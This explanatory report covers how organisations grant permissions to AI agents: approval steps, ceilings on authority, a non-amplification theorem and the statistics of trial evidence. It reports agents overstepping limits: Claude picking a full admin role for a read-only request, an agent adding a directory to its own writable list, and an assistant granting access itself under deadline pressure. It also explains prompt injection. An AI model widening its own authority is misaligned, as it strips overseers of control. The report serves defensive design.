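# Granting new permissions to AI systems: approval procedures and technical barriers

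## What it means for an AI system to gain authority

AI agents are AI systems that act through tools. A language model reads a request, chooses a command to run or a service to call, checks the result and repeats this until the job is done. An agent's authority is the set of effects that the surrounding computers will actually permit it to cause, such as writing a file or deploying code. Organisations have long had procedures for giving authority to employees and ordinary programs, but the procedures for agents are new, and an agent can end up with more authority than anyone decided to give it.

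Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account, and an automatic check on its actions blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. The description is very short and comes from an August announcement promoting that check. Anthropic does not say whether Claude or someone else was to hold the role, but either way the account would have gained an administrator that nobody had decided to create.

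### Capability, tools and authority

Claude knew how to assign cloud roles and had a tool for doing so. Its credentials would presumably have allowed the assignment too, since Anthropic credits its own check, not the cloud provider's permission system, with catching it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes these as competence, affordance and authority. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Most writing on AI calls this capability, meaning what a system can do if nothing stops it. Affordance is the set of actions that the harness makes available. The harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and settings. Authority is what the surrounding system then allows to happen.

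An AI system's capability and its authority can change independently. A new model may plan deployments far better than the old one and still have no production credential, and an administrator can give a production credential to a model that deploys badly. A good test record suggests that an agent would use authority competently, but as Zhang and Zhang point out, it does not show that the agent resists manipulation or that a modified version of it deserves the same trust.

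A valid credential does not by itself give an AI system authority either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and delegation allow it. Suppose a user gives an agent a task, the agent starts a sub-agent, and the sub-agent calls a payment service. The service can correctly verify the sub-agent's identity and still make a payment that the user never delegated. To be authorised, the payment must trace back to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts and who may grant it authority.

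*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes another gap, in which an agent can perform an action and has legitimate access to the resources, but the evidence and conditions that once justified the access no longer do.

### Four ways authority grows

The most visible way for an AI system to gain authority is an explicit grant, a recorded decision that gives a particular system particular authority under stated conditions. Explicit grants mostly go wrong by being too broad or by lasting longer than they are needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. By Anthropic's count, 5% of these rules allow any shell command outright, and another 43% allow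 an interpreter such as Python with any arguments. Interpreter rules look narrower but are about as broad in practice, because a Python program can do nearly everything the shell can. Probably few of the users who wrote these rules meant to grant that much authority.

A new tool or credential gives an AI system more authority even when the wording of its permissions stays the same. Zhang and Zhang list the usual ways this happens: someone turns on network access, opens more of the file system, adds a credential, or replaces the implementation behind a tool without changing its name. For example, an agent with permission to "run the tests" gains much more authority if someone leaves a production key in the test environment.

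Inheritance occurs when a system changes, or creates another system, while the old grant stays in force. Zhang and Zhang imagine a coding agent with authority to diagnose a failing test. The agent stores untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, or passes the next phase to a sub-agent that handles releases. If the session's grant persists, the altered system can inherit repository, network or deployment authority, even though the user evaluated only the original agent.

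Self-widening occurs when an AI system expands its own authority or loosens its own limits. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) reports a case in which a user wanted a file created, but the agent lacked permission to write in the user's home directory. The agent added that directory to its own list of writable locations.

The categories overlap. A sub-agent may bring a new tool with it, and an agent may find a credential because it went looking for one. The billing role is also hard to classify. If Claude meant the role for itself, it was trying to widen its own authority, but if it meant the role for a colleague, it was about to make a far too broad grant in its principal's name.

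### Why access control for programs and employees fits poorly

Conventional access control ties permissions to an identity, such as a user account or a program, and assumes that whatever is behind it stays roughly the same. That is reasonable for a payroll program, because a reviewer can list its operations and new versions go through a release process. An agent, however, chooses its actions while running and may discover more tools and other agents. For this reason, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls it impractical to govern agents with methods that assume a predefined set of states.

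Employees are a better comparison, since they improvise too. But Shajari argues that organisations can give staff broad access because supervision, professional judgement and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation also restrain them. An employee with the skill and permission to do something will often refrain because it looks wrong in the circumstances. Some of these restraints carry over to software. An organisation can turn supervision into a human sign-off and write its procedures down as policy. But an agent has no career to risk, and nobody can count on it to recognise the exceptional case and hold back, whereas many engineers would at least pause before making somebody an account administrator just to show them an invoice.

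Employees accumulate permissions they no longer need. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access vendor Immuta, described how someone gets access for a temporary project and keeps it long afterwards. He considers the problem with agents different, because an agent may work for several employees with different permissions and may create another agent to do part of the job. This is a vendor's opinion, and his description of employees would also fit many agents.

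A harder problem is that the authorised agent itself changes. Zhang and Zhang describe the resulting dilemma. A broad grant lets the agent finish its work but passes to every later version without notice. A narrow, fixed grant prevents this, but it either stops a useful agent from completing its task or brings back so many confirmation requests that the user tires of them. Letting permissions follow whatever the agent claims to need doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would then be helping to justify expanding its own authority.

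A grant of authority can also become outdated when the agent hasn't changed. When a coding agent moves from testing to deployment, its model, harness and list of tools may be identical, but its next action affects a live system. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose evaluators assumed certain levels of market volatility and liquidity. A severe disruption would make those assumptions false without changing the agent. How often grants become outdated in these ways is an open question. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model but have not measured the frequency.

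Most of what an approval procedure for agents needs is decades old. Access control that re-checks its conditions during use predates language-model agents, as Shajari acknowledges, and Surapani and colleagues write that none of the individual principles in their review is new.

### The older security ideas

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For example, a program that reads a bill does not need permission to delete the account. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is hard to apply to AI agents because nobody knows the whole job in advance, so nobody can be sure what the smallest set is.

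Most technical barriers on agents derive from the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended it to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-resistant, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the day, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was already too big for such testing. For agents, the enforcement point is the component outside the AI system that checks an action just before it takes effect. Complete mediation means that every route to a protected effect passes through an enforcement point. A learned classifier like the one that caught the billing role can usefully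 check actions, but nobody can test it as completely as Anderson wanted.

Separation of duties prevents any one party from completing a sensitive action alone. For example, the clerk who enters a payment does not also approve it. For an agent, the natural division is between proposing an action and authorising it. According to *AgentCap* (2026), tool-using agents merge these two steps. In the *AgentCap* design, the model still chooses the action, but a separate gateway decides whether to forward it. The same division can apply to changes to the agent's permissions, so that the agent may ask for more authority but somebody else has to decide whether to grant it.

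A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse authority it holds for another purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. Security engineers call such a ticket a capability, as Saltzer and Schroeder do in their glossary,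 but this term can be confused with the AI sense of the word.

Prompt injection is the modern form of the confused deputy problem. It occurs when an AI system follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. For example, a line on a web page might tell an agent to send a private file to a stranger. The page's author has no authority over the file but uses the user's authority through the agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, and not only as a weakness in how models learn.

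Some systems now resist prompt injection well. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic check switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode. Even without the check, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The evaluation covered only 72 scenarios, however, so whoever grants authority to an agent still has to allow for attacks that were not tested.

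### From proposal to audit

In a hypothetical case, a software team has a coding agent that may edit and test one repository, which holds the code of a single service. The team now wants the agent to deploy that service to production, the live version that customers use, up to 10 times a day for 90 days, or 900 deployments at most. The agent can already write a working deployment script and run it in the shell its harness provides, but it cannot deploy because it has no production credential. The request is therefore only for authority, since the agent already has the capability and tools.

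A team could paste a production key into an agent's settings in a minute. An orderly procedure takes longer, but at each step the team settles a question that pasting the key leaves open.

1. Proposal: what exactly would change? The team writes a request that has no effect until someone approves it. The request names the service, the daily limit and the end date, and with them the ceiling, the most authority that the grant can ever make available.
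2. Evaluation: does the evidence support the change? A record of clean edits and passing tests is weak evidence that the agent would recognise a bad release and withdraw it.
3. Attestation: which system did the evaluators examine, and what did they find? A signed statement that others can check ties the findings to one model in one harness.
4. Approval: who decides? The answer should not be the agent, nor anyone who merely passes on the agent's opinion of itself.
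5. Staged use: how much of the ceiling may the agent use now? This part is its active authority. It might begin at one deployment a day, and the team should settle beforehand what would reduce it or end it.
6. Barrier: can the agent obtain or keep authority by some other route? A write barrier is a check at the point where a system saves a change, and it refuses changes to authority or its limits unless they come by the approved route. On day 90 the agent should find no way to move its own end date.
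7. Audit: does the authority in force match what people approved? To find out, an auditor needs the refusals as well as the grants.

Software teams already use many of these steps when they grant permissions to people and ordinary programs. Most of the designs that adapt the steps to AI agents come from 2026 preprints and are supported by small, constructed tests. Shajari's design, for example, has run only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker.

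The steps also don't always happen in the numbered order. The barrier has to be in place before the agent receives any new permissions, or the agent could bypass the approval. The team may also have to repeat completed steps. If it replaces the model on day 40, for example, the evaluators will have examined a different system from the one the team deploys.

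## Setting an outer limit and writing the request

The team has to set the outer limit on the coding agent's permissions before it considers any of the agent's requests. Once the principal has approved that limit, no request from the agent can raise it.

The outer limit has to be set first because an agent's requests depend on the agent's own state. In Zhang and Zhang's example, someone replaces a local test runner with one that also reports to a remote server. The task is the same, but running the tests now requires network access, so the agent can truthfully report that it needs more authority. An attacker who alters the agent's memory or tools can create such needs deliberately. If the agent were granted whatever authority it needed, the attacker would decide how much it gets.

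A result from 1976 shows that no general method can work out everything a new permission might lead to. The team therefore needs a ceiling, because it can't rely on identifying and refusing every dangerous permission individually.

### Why no algorithm can predict every leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table. Its rows stand for users and programs, its columns for the things they use, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs basic operations that can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a row or column. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

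A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that lacked it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a particular right. People often share rights on purpose, so a leak isn't always bad. Before giving away a right, an owner therefore removes everyone she trusts, including herself, from the table and then asks whether the remaining users could pass the right on.

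For some systems, it is easy to tell whether a right can leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, describe a system in which Alice owns a file and nobody has the right to read it. The only command that grants "read" requires the person granting it to have it already, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone. The right "own" can leak immediately, because Alice can create a new file and become its owner.

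Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. In the proof, the table imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row of the table, the symbols become rights, and ownership links each cell to the next. Commands carry out the machine's steps and create another row when it needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible. For at least one fixed system, no algorithm gives the correct answer for every starting table.

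The result does not prevent anyone from proving that one particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Restrictions can also make the question decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly:

- If each command performs only one basic operation, the question is decidable. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original analysis of this case, but their corrected proof supports the same conclusion. Few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.
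- If no command can create anything, the table stays finite and the question is decidable. However, it is PSPACE-complete, which in practice probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the table.
- If commands can never delete or destroy anything, the question remains undecidable, according to a lecture summary from Purdue University.
- If the designers choose the rules carefully, the question can even be easy. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* cites a specific system, also from 1976, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

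The restrictions that would help most don't fit AI agents, which routinely create files, tools and sub-agents. Any real computer has limited storage, so the question is decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it easy. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for a language model connected to a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting the agent's context and running time makes the problem decidable, but it is again PSPACE-complete.

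If a grant has an outer limit, nobody has to predict all of its consequences. The principal fixes a set of effects in advance, and the enforcement point only has to compare each action with that set as it comes up.

### Active authority under the ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant fixes the ceiling and a smaller starting level of active authority. Whenever someone proposes a different level, the enforcement point applies one rule:

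active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so the agent gets only what appears in both sets. For numerical limits, the smaller number applies. Suppose the ceiling is ten deployments a day of the team's orders service. A proposal for twelve a day of both the orders and billing services would be reduced to ten a day of the orders service. A proposal for three a day of the orders service would pass unchanged.

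Granting only the requested permissions that fall within the outer limit can leave a combination that nobody wanted. Suppose an agent requests permission to deploy new versions and restore old ones, but the limit allows only deployment. The agent could then release a bad version and be unable to withdraw it. A team may prefer to reject such a request and have somebody rewrite it.

Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time without approval, but it can grow only when the evidence named in the grant is present. No evidence can raise the ceiling itself, which only a new grant from the principal can replace. The grant separately lists which changes can be made to the agent without ending the grant.

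Zhang and Zhang have no general method for choosing the ceiling. A ceiling that is too high protects little, and one that is too low keeps interrupting useful work. For the deployment agent, the team might start from the number of releases it makes and the damage it could repair.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain premises, an agent cannot cause protected effects outside the ceilings that its principal has issued, however much the agent changes. They call this non-amplification. The core of the proof is a chain, in which ⊆ means "lies entirely within":

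actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The chain holds only if the surrounding system meets five conditions.

1. Complete mediation: every protected effect comes from an action that the enforcement point admitted. Suppose the repository has an old rule that automatically deploys anything merged into the main branch. An agent that may merge code can then deploy without passing the enforcement point, and nothing counts its deployments.
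2. A sound view of effects: an action does no more than the enforcement point believes it can do. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the enforcement point. The agent runs the tests, which it may do, but sends the output to an outside server. The enforcement point sees only a request for a local test and admits it. The agent can repeat this any number of times.
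3. Sound admission: the enforcement point admits only requests that lie within the active authority. A faulty check might count deployments but never look at the name of the service, so that the agent could deploy any service ten times a day.
4. Containment: active authority stays within the ceiling, for the agent and for all its sub-agents. The intersection rule ensures this for the agent. Each sub-agent must get no more than its parent has, and the line of delegation must be finite, so that it always leads back to a ceiling that the principal issued. If a sub-agent instead inherits the credentials of the server it runs on, it might get a database password that its parent never had.
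5. Integrity: the agent cannot alter the enforcement point, its record of grants or its log. If the agent could move its end date from day 90 to day 900, every later check would pass, but against a ceiling that the principal never set.

The rest of the proof takes the actions one at a time. Before the enforcement point admits any action, there are no protected effects. Each action it admits adds only effects within a ceiling, so the total also stays within a ceiling.

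The full version of the theorem also requires each action to be covered by a single grant. Otherwise, an agent with one grant to read production settings and another to write to a public repository could combine them to justify copying the settings into the repository, which the principal never meant to allow.

A sound view of effects is probably the hardest condition to meet. An agent with a shell can run any program, so calculating exactly what it could do runs into the same barrier as predicting leaks. Zhang and Zhang therefore require the enforcement point to overestimate what an action could do. It may refuse some harmless actions as a result, but it must never underestimate an action's effects.

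A request can easily understate the effects of a permission, as the deployment agent shows. The agent writes the code it deploys, and that code runs with the orders service's credentials. Permission to deploy can therefore amount to permission to read every customer record the service can reach. The team has to count these effects as part of deployment, and it can reduce the risk by requiring an engineer to review each change before the agent deploys it.

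Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem limits only which effects can occur. An agent could release ten broken versions a day without exceeding its ceiling. It could also read a secret under one grant and disclose it in a message under another, because each action is permitted on its own. Preventing such leaks requires separate controls on where information may go.

### Comparing two sets of permissions

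To let authority shrink freely but not grow, the enforcement point must be able to distinguish a reduction from an expansion. Shajari treats one set of permissions as contained in another if it is no more permissive in any respect. The comparison covers actions, resources, numerical limits, delegation and required approvals. Two sets are incomparable if each allows something the other does not.

For example, suppose the agent may currently deploy the orders service three times a day, and an engineer has to confirm each deployment.

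| Proposed authority | Compared with current authority |
|---|---|
| Two deployments a day of the orders service, each confirmed | Narrower |
| Five deployments a day of the orders service, each confirmed | Wider |
| Three deployments a day of the orders service, without confirmation | Wider |
| One deployment a day of the orders service, without confirmation | Incomparable |
| One deployment a day each of the orders and billing services, all confirmed | Incomparable |

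Removing the confirmation widens the agent's authority even though the list of permitted actions stays the same. A reviewer who compares only the lists would miss this.

By definition, an incomparable change permits something that was previously forbidden, and nobody has approved it. This is true even if the exchange looks fair because the agent gives something up. The last proposal in the table reduces the total number of deployments from three to two, but giving up two deployments of the orders service does nothing to protect the billing service.

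Letting agents swap permissions freely would also make approval pointless. An agent could trade one permission for a second, then the second for a third, and eventually use everything under the ceiling without asking for a wider set. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat any change that does more than narrow the set as an expansion. Such a change needs the same evidence as a wider set if it stays within the ceiling, and a new grant if it reaches outside, as the billing proposal does.

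Narrowing a grant never lets the agent do anything new, but it can still do harm. If the agent can still deploy but can no longer restore the previous version, its mistakes last longer. Before narrowing a grant, someone should check that the agent or an engineer can still undo the actions the agent is allowed to take.

### What a proposal should contain

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* is an opinion piece by Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products. He describes testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request.

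Vuppala's remedy is to make the request much more specific. In his hypothetical example, an employee asks the assistant to get her access to a customer's dashboard. After she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. A different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

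A request for longer-lasting authority, like the deployment agent's, needs more detail:

- Exact effects and resources. The proposal should identify resources by their system identifiers, because people can change display names or give two things the same name. It should also include indirect effects. For example, permission to install a package usually includes permission to run the package's installation scripts.
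- Numerical limits, with the period over which they apply. "Ten a day" by the calendar allows twenty deployments within a few minutes around midnight. Ten in any 24 hours does not.
- An expiry date, and a total count where one makes sense. The enforcement point can then end the grant without anyone having to remember it.
- The reason for the request. An approver who knows the reason may see a narrower way to achieve the same thing, and an auditor can later tell whether the reason still applies.
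- The evidence offered, with its origin, so that the evaluators can see how much of it the agent produced about itself.
- A way back. The proposal should state who can withdraw the authority and how, what the agent may still do afterwards, and which effects nobody can undo.

### One use, a fixed period or a standing role

Emily's assistant gets permission for a single use. The deployment team wants a temporary permission that lasts 90 days. The team could also put the agent in a standing role, such as "deployer", which lasts until somebody removes it.

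| | One-time permission | Temporary permission | Standing role |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One action on one resource | Named actions until a date or total is reached | Whatever the role includes, now or later |
| Decisions for the deployment agent | Up to 900 in 90 days | One, plus any renewal | One |
| Main weakness | Approvers tire and stop reading | The purpose may end before the permission does | It can outlive its purpose, and grows if someone adds to the role |
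| Best use | Rare or irreversible actions | A task with a known end | Stable duties that someone reviews regularly |

A one-time permission gives the tightest control, but only if people read what they approve. With ten routine deployments a day, they will probably stop reading before long. A standing role avoids this problem but gives the team less control over what the agent can do later, because an administrator who adds a permission to the role for one employee also gives it to the agent. A 90-day permission is a reasonable compromise for the deployment agent. The team could still require separate approval for an unusually risky release, such as one that changes the database's structure.

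One-time permissions also need a rule for retries. If the system saves Emily's request but the reply gets lost, the assistant will try again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A deployment system needs the same rule, or a lost reply could cause a second deployment.

Existing standards can express narrow permissions. OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that lets a program request one action on one resource. Another extension, Token Exchange, lets an agent act for a user under its own identity, so the record shows both the agent and the user. As Biometric Update notes, neither extension determines what a user may delegate, so the organisation still has to decide that and enforce it.

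### Applying exactly what the user saw

A carefully written proposal is of little use if something changes after the user approves it but before it is applied. The agent might send the server a different version from the one it showed the user, or somebody might edit the settings so that the approved change has a different effect.

*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this in an agent framework built for a foreign trade assistant. The agent can learn skills, which are packages of instructions and reference files. A skill can't add new tools, but loading one can make existing plugins available to the agent, so users have good reason to check changes.

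The agent can read skills and propose changes to them, but it has no command for writing them. A change goes through the following steps:

1. The agent proposes to create, update or patch a skill. The server validates the proposal and stores it.
2. The user sees the full proposal, including every file it would write. The model gets only a receipt.
3. When the user confirms, the confirmation refers to the stored proposal by its identifier. The server applies its stored copy and ignores any new text that arrives with the confirmation.
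4. If someone has changed the skill since the agent made the proposal, the server refuses the update. This includes changes that occur during confirmation. The server's routine count of how often the agent uses a skill does not count as a change.
5. The server keeps one previous version, so the user can undo the change.

Proposals also expire, and repeating a confirmation does no harm. In an earlier open-source release, only the user interface enforced confirmation, so a program that contacted the server directly could presumably have skipped it. The current release passes 55 unit tests of the proposal mechanism. These show that the software follows its rules in the cases the developers thought of, but not whether users read the files before confirming or notice a harmful instruction in one of them.

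The deployment team can use the same method. The approver confirms a stored proposal, and the permission system creates the grant from that text, without asking the agent what the approver agreed to. If someone has changed the agent's existing permissions since the team wrote the proposal, the system rejects the proposal and the team must resubmit it.

### The deployment proposal in full

A hurried team might write: "Give the coding agent production access so that it can release fixes faster. It has passed its tests. We will review this later." The table shows this request next to a full version.

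| | Vague proposal | Full proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "The coding agent" | The coding agent in its current version, with its model and harness identified. Sub-agents may not deploy. |
| Effects | "Production access" | Deploy a new version of the orders service. Restore the version that was live before, at most once per deployment. The enforcement point refuses every other production action. |
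| Resources | None named | The orders repository and the production orders service, by system identifier. Through the code it deploys, the agent can also affect the orders database, which the service reads and writes. |
| Conditions | None | An engineer has reviewed every change in the version, and its tests have passed. |
| Limits | None | At most 10 deployments in any 24 hours and 900 in total. The agent starts at one a day. |
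| Expiry | "Later" | 90 days after approval, at a stated date and time. No automatic renewal, and unused deployments lapse. |
| Reason | "Faster" | Tested fixes wait until an engineer is free to release them. |
| Evidence | "Passed its tests" | The agent's record of edits and tests, and the results of a rehearsal that another team ran on a copy of the service, with some deliberately faulty versions. |
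| Way back | None | The engineer on call can revoke the deployment credential at any time and restore the previous version. The agent keeps its permission to edit and test. Restoring a version does not repair data that a bad release has already changed. |

An administrator carrying out the vague proposal would have to decide what "production access" means. The quickest choice may be an existing role with broad control, like the administrator role Claude chose when someone wanted to read billing data. The agent could then deploy the billing service, read stored passwords or change the deployment system itself, all within the wording the approver accepted.

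Under the vague grant, an ordinary fault, such as a failing test that sends the agent into a loop of fixing and releasing, could also lead to 200 deployments in a night. Under the full proposal, the enforcement point would stop the agent after the first deployment in the opening stage, and after the tenth at the full limit. The vague grant would still be in force on day 91, because nobody had set a date for "later", and a sub-agent could use it too.

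Under the full proposal, a reviewer can still miss a bad change, and a release can still damage the orders database before anyone restores the old version. But the approver can see these risks and decide whether to accept them. Under the vague proposal, the agent could delete the billing database even if every condition of the non-amplification theorem held, because the ceiling would include permission to do so.

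## Judging whether the evidence supports the request

The evidence for the deployment proposal is the agent's own record of edits and tests, and a rehearsal that another team ran on a copy of the orders service. A reviewer has to judge whether this justifies up to 900 deployments to production. The reviewer can use elementary probability to calculate how much a run of successful trials proves, which is less than most people expect.

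### How many clean trials are enough

The team first has to define a failure. Suppose a deployment counts as a failure if an engineer has to withdraw it or repair data afterwards. Let p be the unknown probability that a deployment fails, and assume for now that p is the same for every deployment and that no deployment affects another.

A single deployment then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n deployments in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would get through 100 deployments without harm 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the rate is any lower. The team needs so many clean trials that an agent with a rate of 1% would rarely manage them. At the customary 95% confidence, "rarely" means no more than 5% of the time:

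(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the team needs 299 clean trials. For 0.1% it needs 2,995. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick estimate.

If one trial fails, the team has to add the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 1%, the smallest n that satisfies this is 473. With two failures it is 628.

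The 95% means that an agent with a rate of 1% or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent's rate is below 1%. Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that does harm only once in 1,000 deployments has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

At ten trial deployments a day, 299 trials take the team about 30 days. The team has to run them on a copy of the service, because at the opening rate of one production deployment a day, they would take more than three times as long as the grant lasts. Even if all 299 trials are clean, the true rate of harmful deployments could still be close to 1%. At 1%, the agent would make about 9 harmful deployments in 900 and would almost certainly make at least one. To expect fewer than one, the team would have to show that the rate is under 1 in 900, which takes 2,695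 clean trials, or about 270 days.

Nine faulty releases may be acceptable in exchange for faster fixes if an engineer withdraws each one within minutes, but not if they corrupt customers' orders. The team can't tell from the trials which kind of failure to expect unless it also records how bad each one was, and a trial run with no failures gives it nothing to record. This is a good reason to keep the engineer's review and the means of reversing a release in the proposal even after a perfect rehearsal.

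### When the count overstates the evidence

The team could run hundreds of trials a day by deploying the same few releases to many copies at once, but these trials would be correlated, meaning that the outcome of one helps predict another. Suppose the rehearsal consists of 30 different releases, each deployed ten times. If a release that works once always works, the repetitions add nothing, and the team has 30 independent trials instead of 300. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

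Repeated trials usually add some information, and a standard approximation from survey sampling estimates how much. If each release has m trials and the correlation between them is ρ, n trials give about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten trials per release and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which is enough to rule out only rates above 5.3%.

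Even researchers who study approval rules can mistake near-identical test cases for separate evidence. An early version of *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) reported results on 280 test cases for a coding agent, but an internal review found that most were near-copies of one another. The rebuilt set has 174 cases, each with a different mechanism.

A random sample can also include too few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of releases change the structure of the database, 299 trials will include about six of them. If all six succeed, the team can rule out only failure rates above 39% for that kind of release. The team should therefore rehearse many more database changes than would come up by chance, and count them separately.

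Repeated attempts to pass are harder to spot, because the final report may mention only the successful one. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing a rehearsal of 299 trials without a failure. If its developers adjust it after each failed rehearsal without improving it, the chance that at least one of ten rehearsals is clean is 40%. If they instead restart the count after each failure, they will eventually get a clean run, after about 1,900 trials on average.

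Extending the test after a failure has a similar effect. Suppose the team plans for 299 clean trials but, after one failure, extends the test to 473. An agent with a 1% failure rate can now pass with no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. To allow for this, the team can set the number of attempts beforehand and divide the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each needs 528 clean trials. The team must also keep count of the attempts, not just record their outcomes.

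Running more trials in a test environment cannot make up for its differences from production. The test copy of the orders service may hold a tenth of the data and have no customers. A release that locks a table for a second in the copy could lock it for minutes in production, and the agent could deploy that release to the copy 3,000 times without anyone noticing the problem.

### Valid evidence and applicable evidence

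Shajari distinguishes between the validity and applicability of evidence, which people often confuse. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the system's present circumstances satisfy the assumptions under which it was obtained. Only evidence that is both can support a claim about the agent.

The clearest example is the trading agent, which its evaluators tested in calm markets. When a crisis breaks their assumptions, the test report is still genuine and has no known mistakes, but it isn't evidence about trading in those conditions. The evidence for the agent's old level of authority no longer applies, which is enough reason to reduce that authority, even if nobody has shown that the agent has become unsafe.

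Shajari ran this case in software with a simulated broker. The agent's model, prompt, tools, credentials and $30,000 ceiling per order stayed the same throughout. In the normal market, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the test switched to an unfamiliar market, the evidence was still valid but no longer applied, so it no longer supported the claim that autonomous trading was safe. The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could no longer place live orders. It could only propose practice orders for a human to approve. The old limits returned when the test switched back to the normal market.

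In a further test, changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect on the agent's authority, because no evidence depended on the theme. Applicability does not decide how much authority to give on weak evidence; the organisation chooses that. When Shajari gave the same evidence to two policies, the cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and removed live trading, while the more permissive one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

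The tests show that the software follows its rules once it knows that the market has changed. They don't show that it would notice a real crisis. The software can respond only to assumptions that someone wrote down. For the deployment team, this means the evaluators should record the database size, traffic level and deployment tool version alongside the 299 clean trials. If the service then gets five times its usual orders on a sales day, anyone can see that the trials don't cover that situation.

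### Skill and resistance to attack

A hostile person can also change the conditions by putting a prompt injection in the bug reports, code comments or documentation for other people's software that the deployment agent reads. Zhang and Zhang warn that competence doesn't show resistance to manipulation. They support this with an argument rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is fairly simple.

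The trial-count calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations the agent will meet later, but an attacker deliberately looks for situations that differ from the trials. If none of the 299 rehearsed releases contained a planted instruction, the team has not tested how the agent responds to one. Skill at deployment may even make an attack worse, because the agent will also be good at deploying whatever the attacker wants.

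The team therefore needs separate tests in which people try to mislead the agent. The same arithmetic applies to these tests, but the results are less reassuring. If the 720 unsuccessful injection attempts in the Trajectory Labs tests were all independent, they would rule out success rates above 0.42%. If the ten runs of each scenario always have the same outcome, they rule out only rates above 4.1%. The right figure is probably between the two.

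A real attacker who has found one scenario that works can use it repeatedly, so a success rate of 1 in 1,000 across all attacks would be little reassurance. Good injection tests make an attack less likely to succeed, but the permission itself has to be restricted enough to limit the damage if one does.

### Evidence the agent can produce itself

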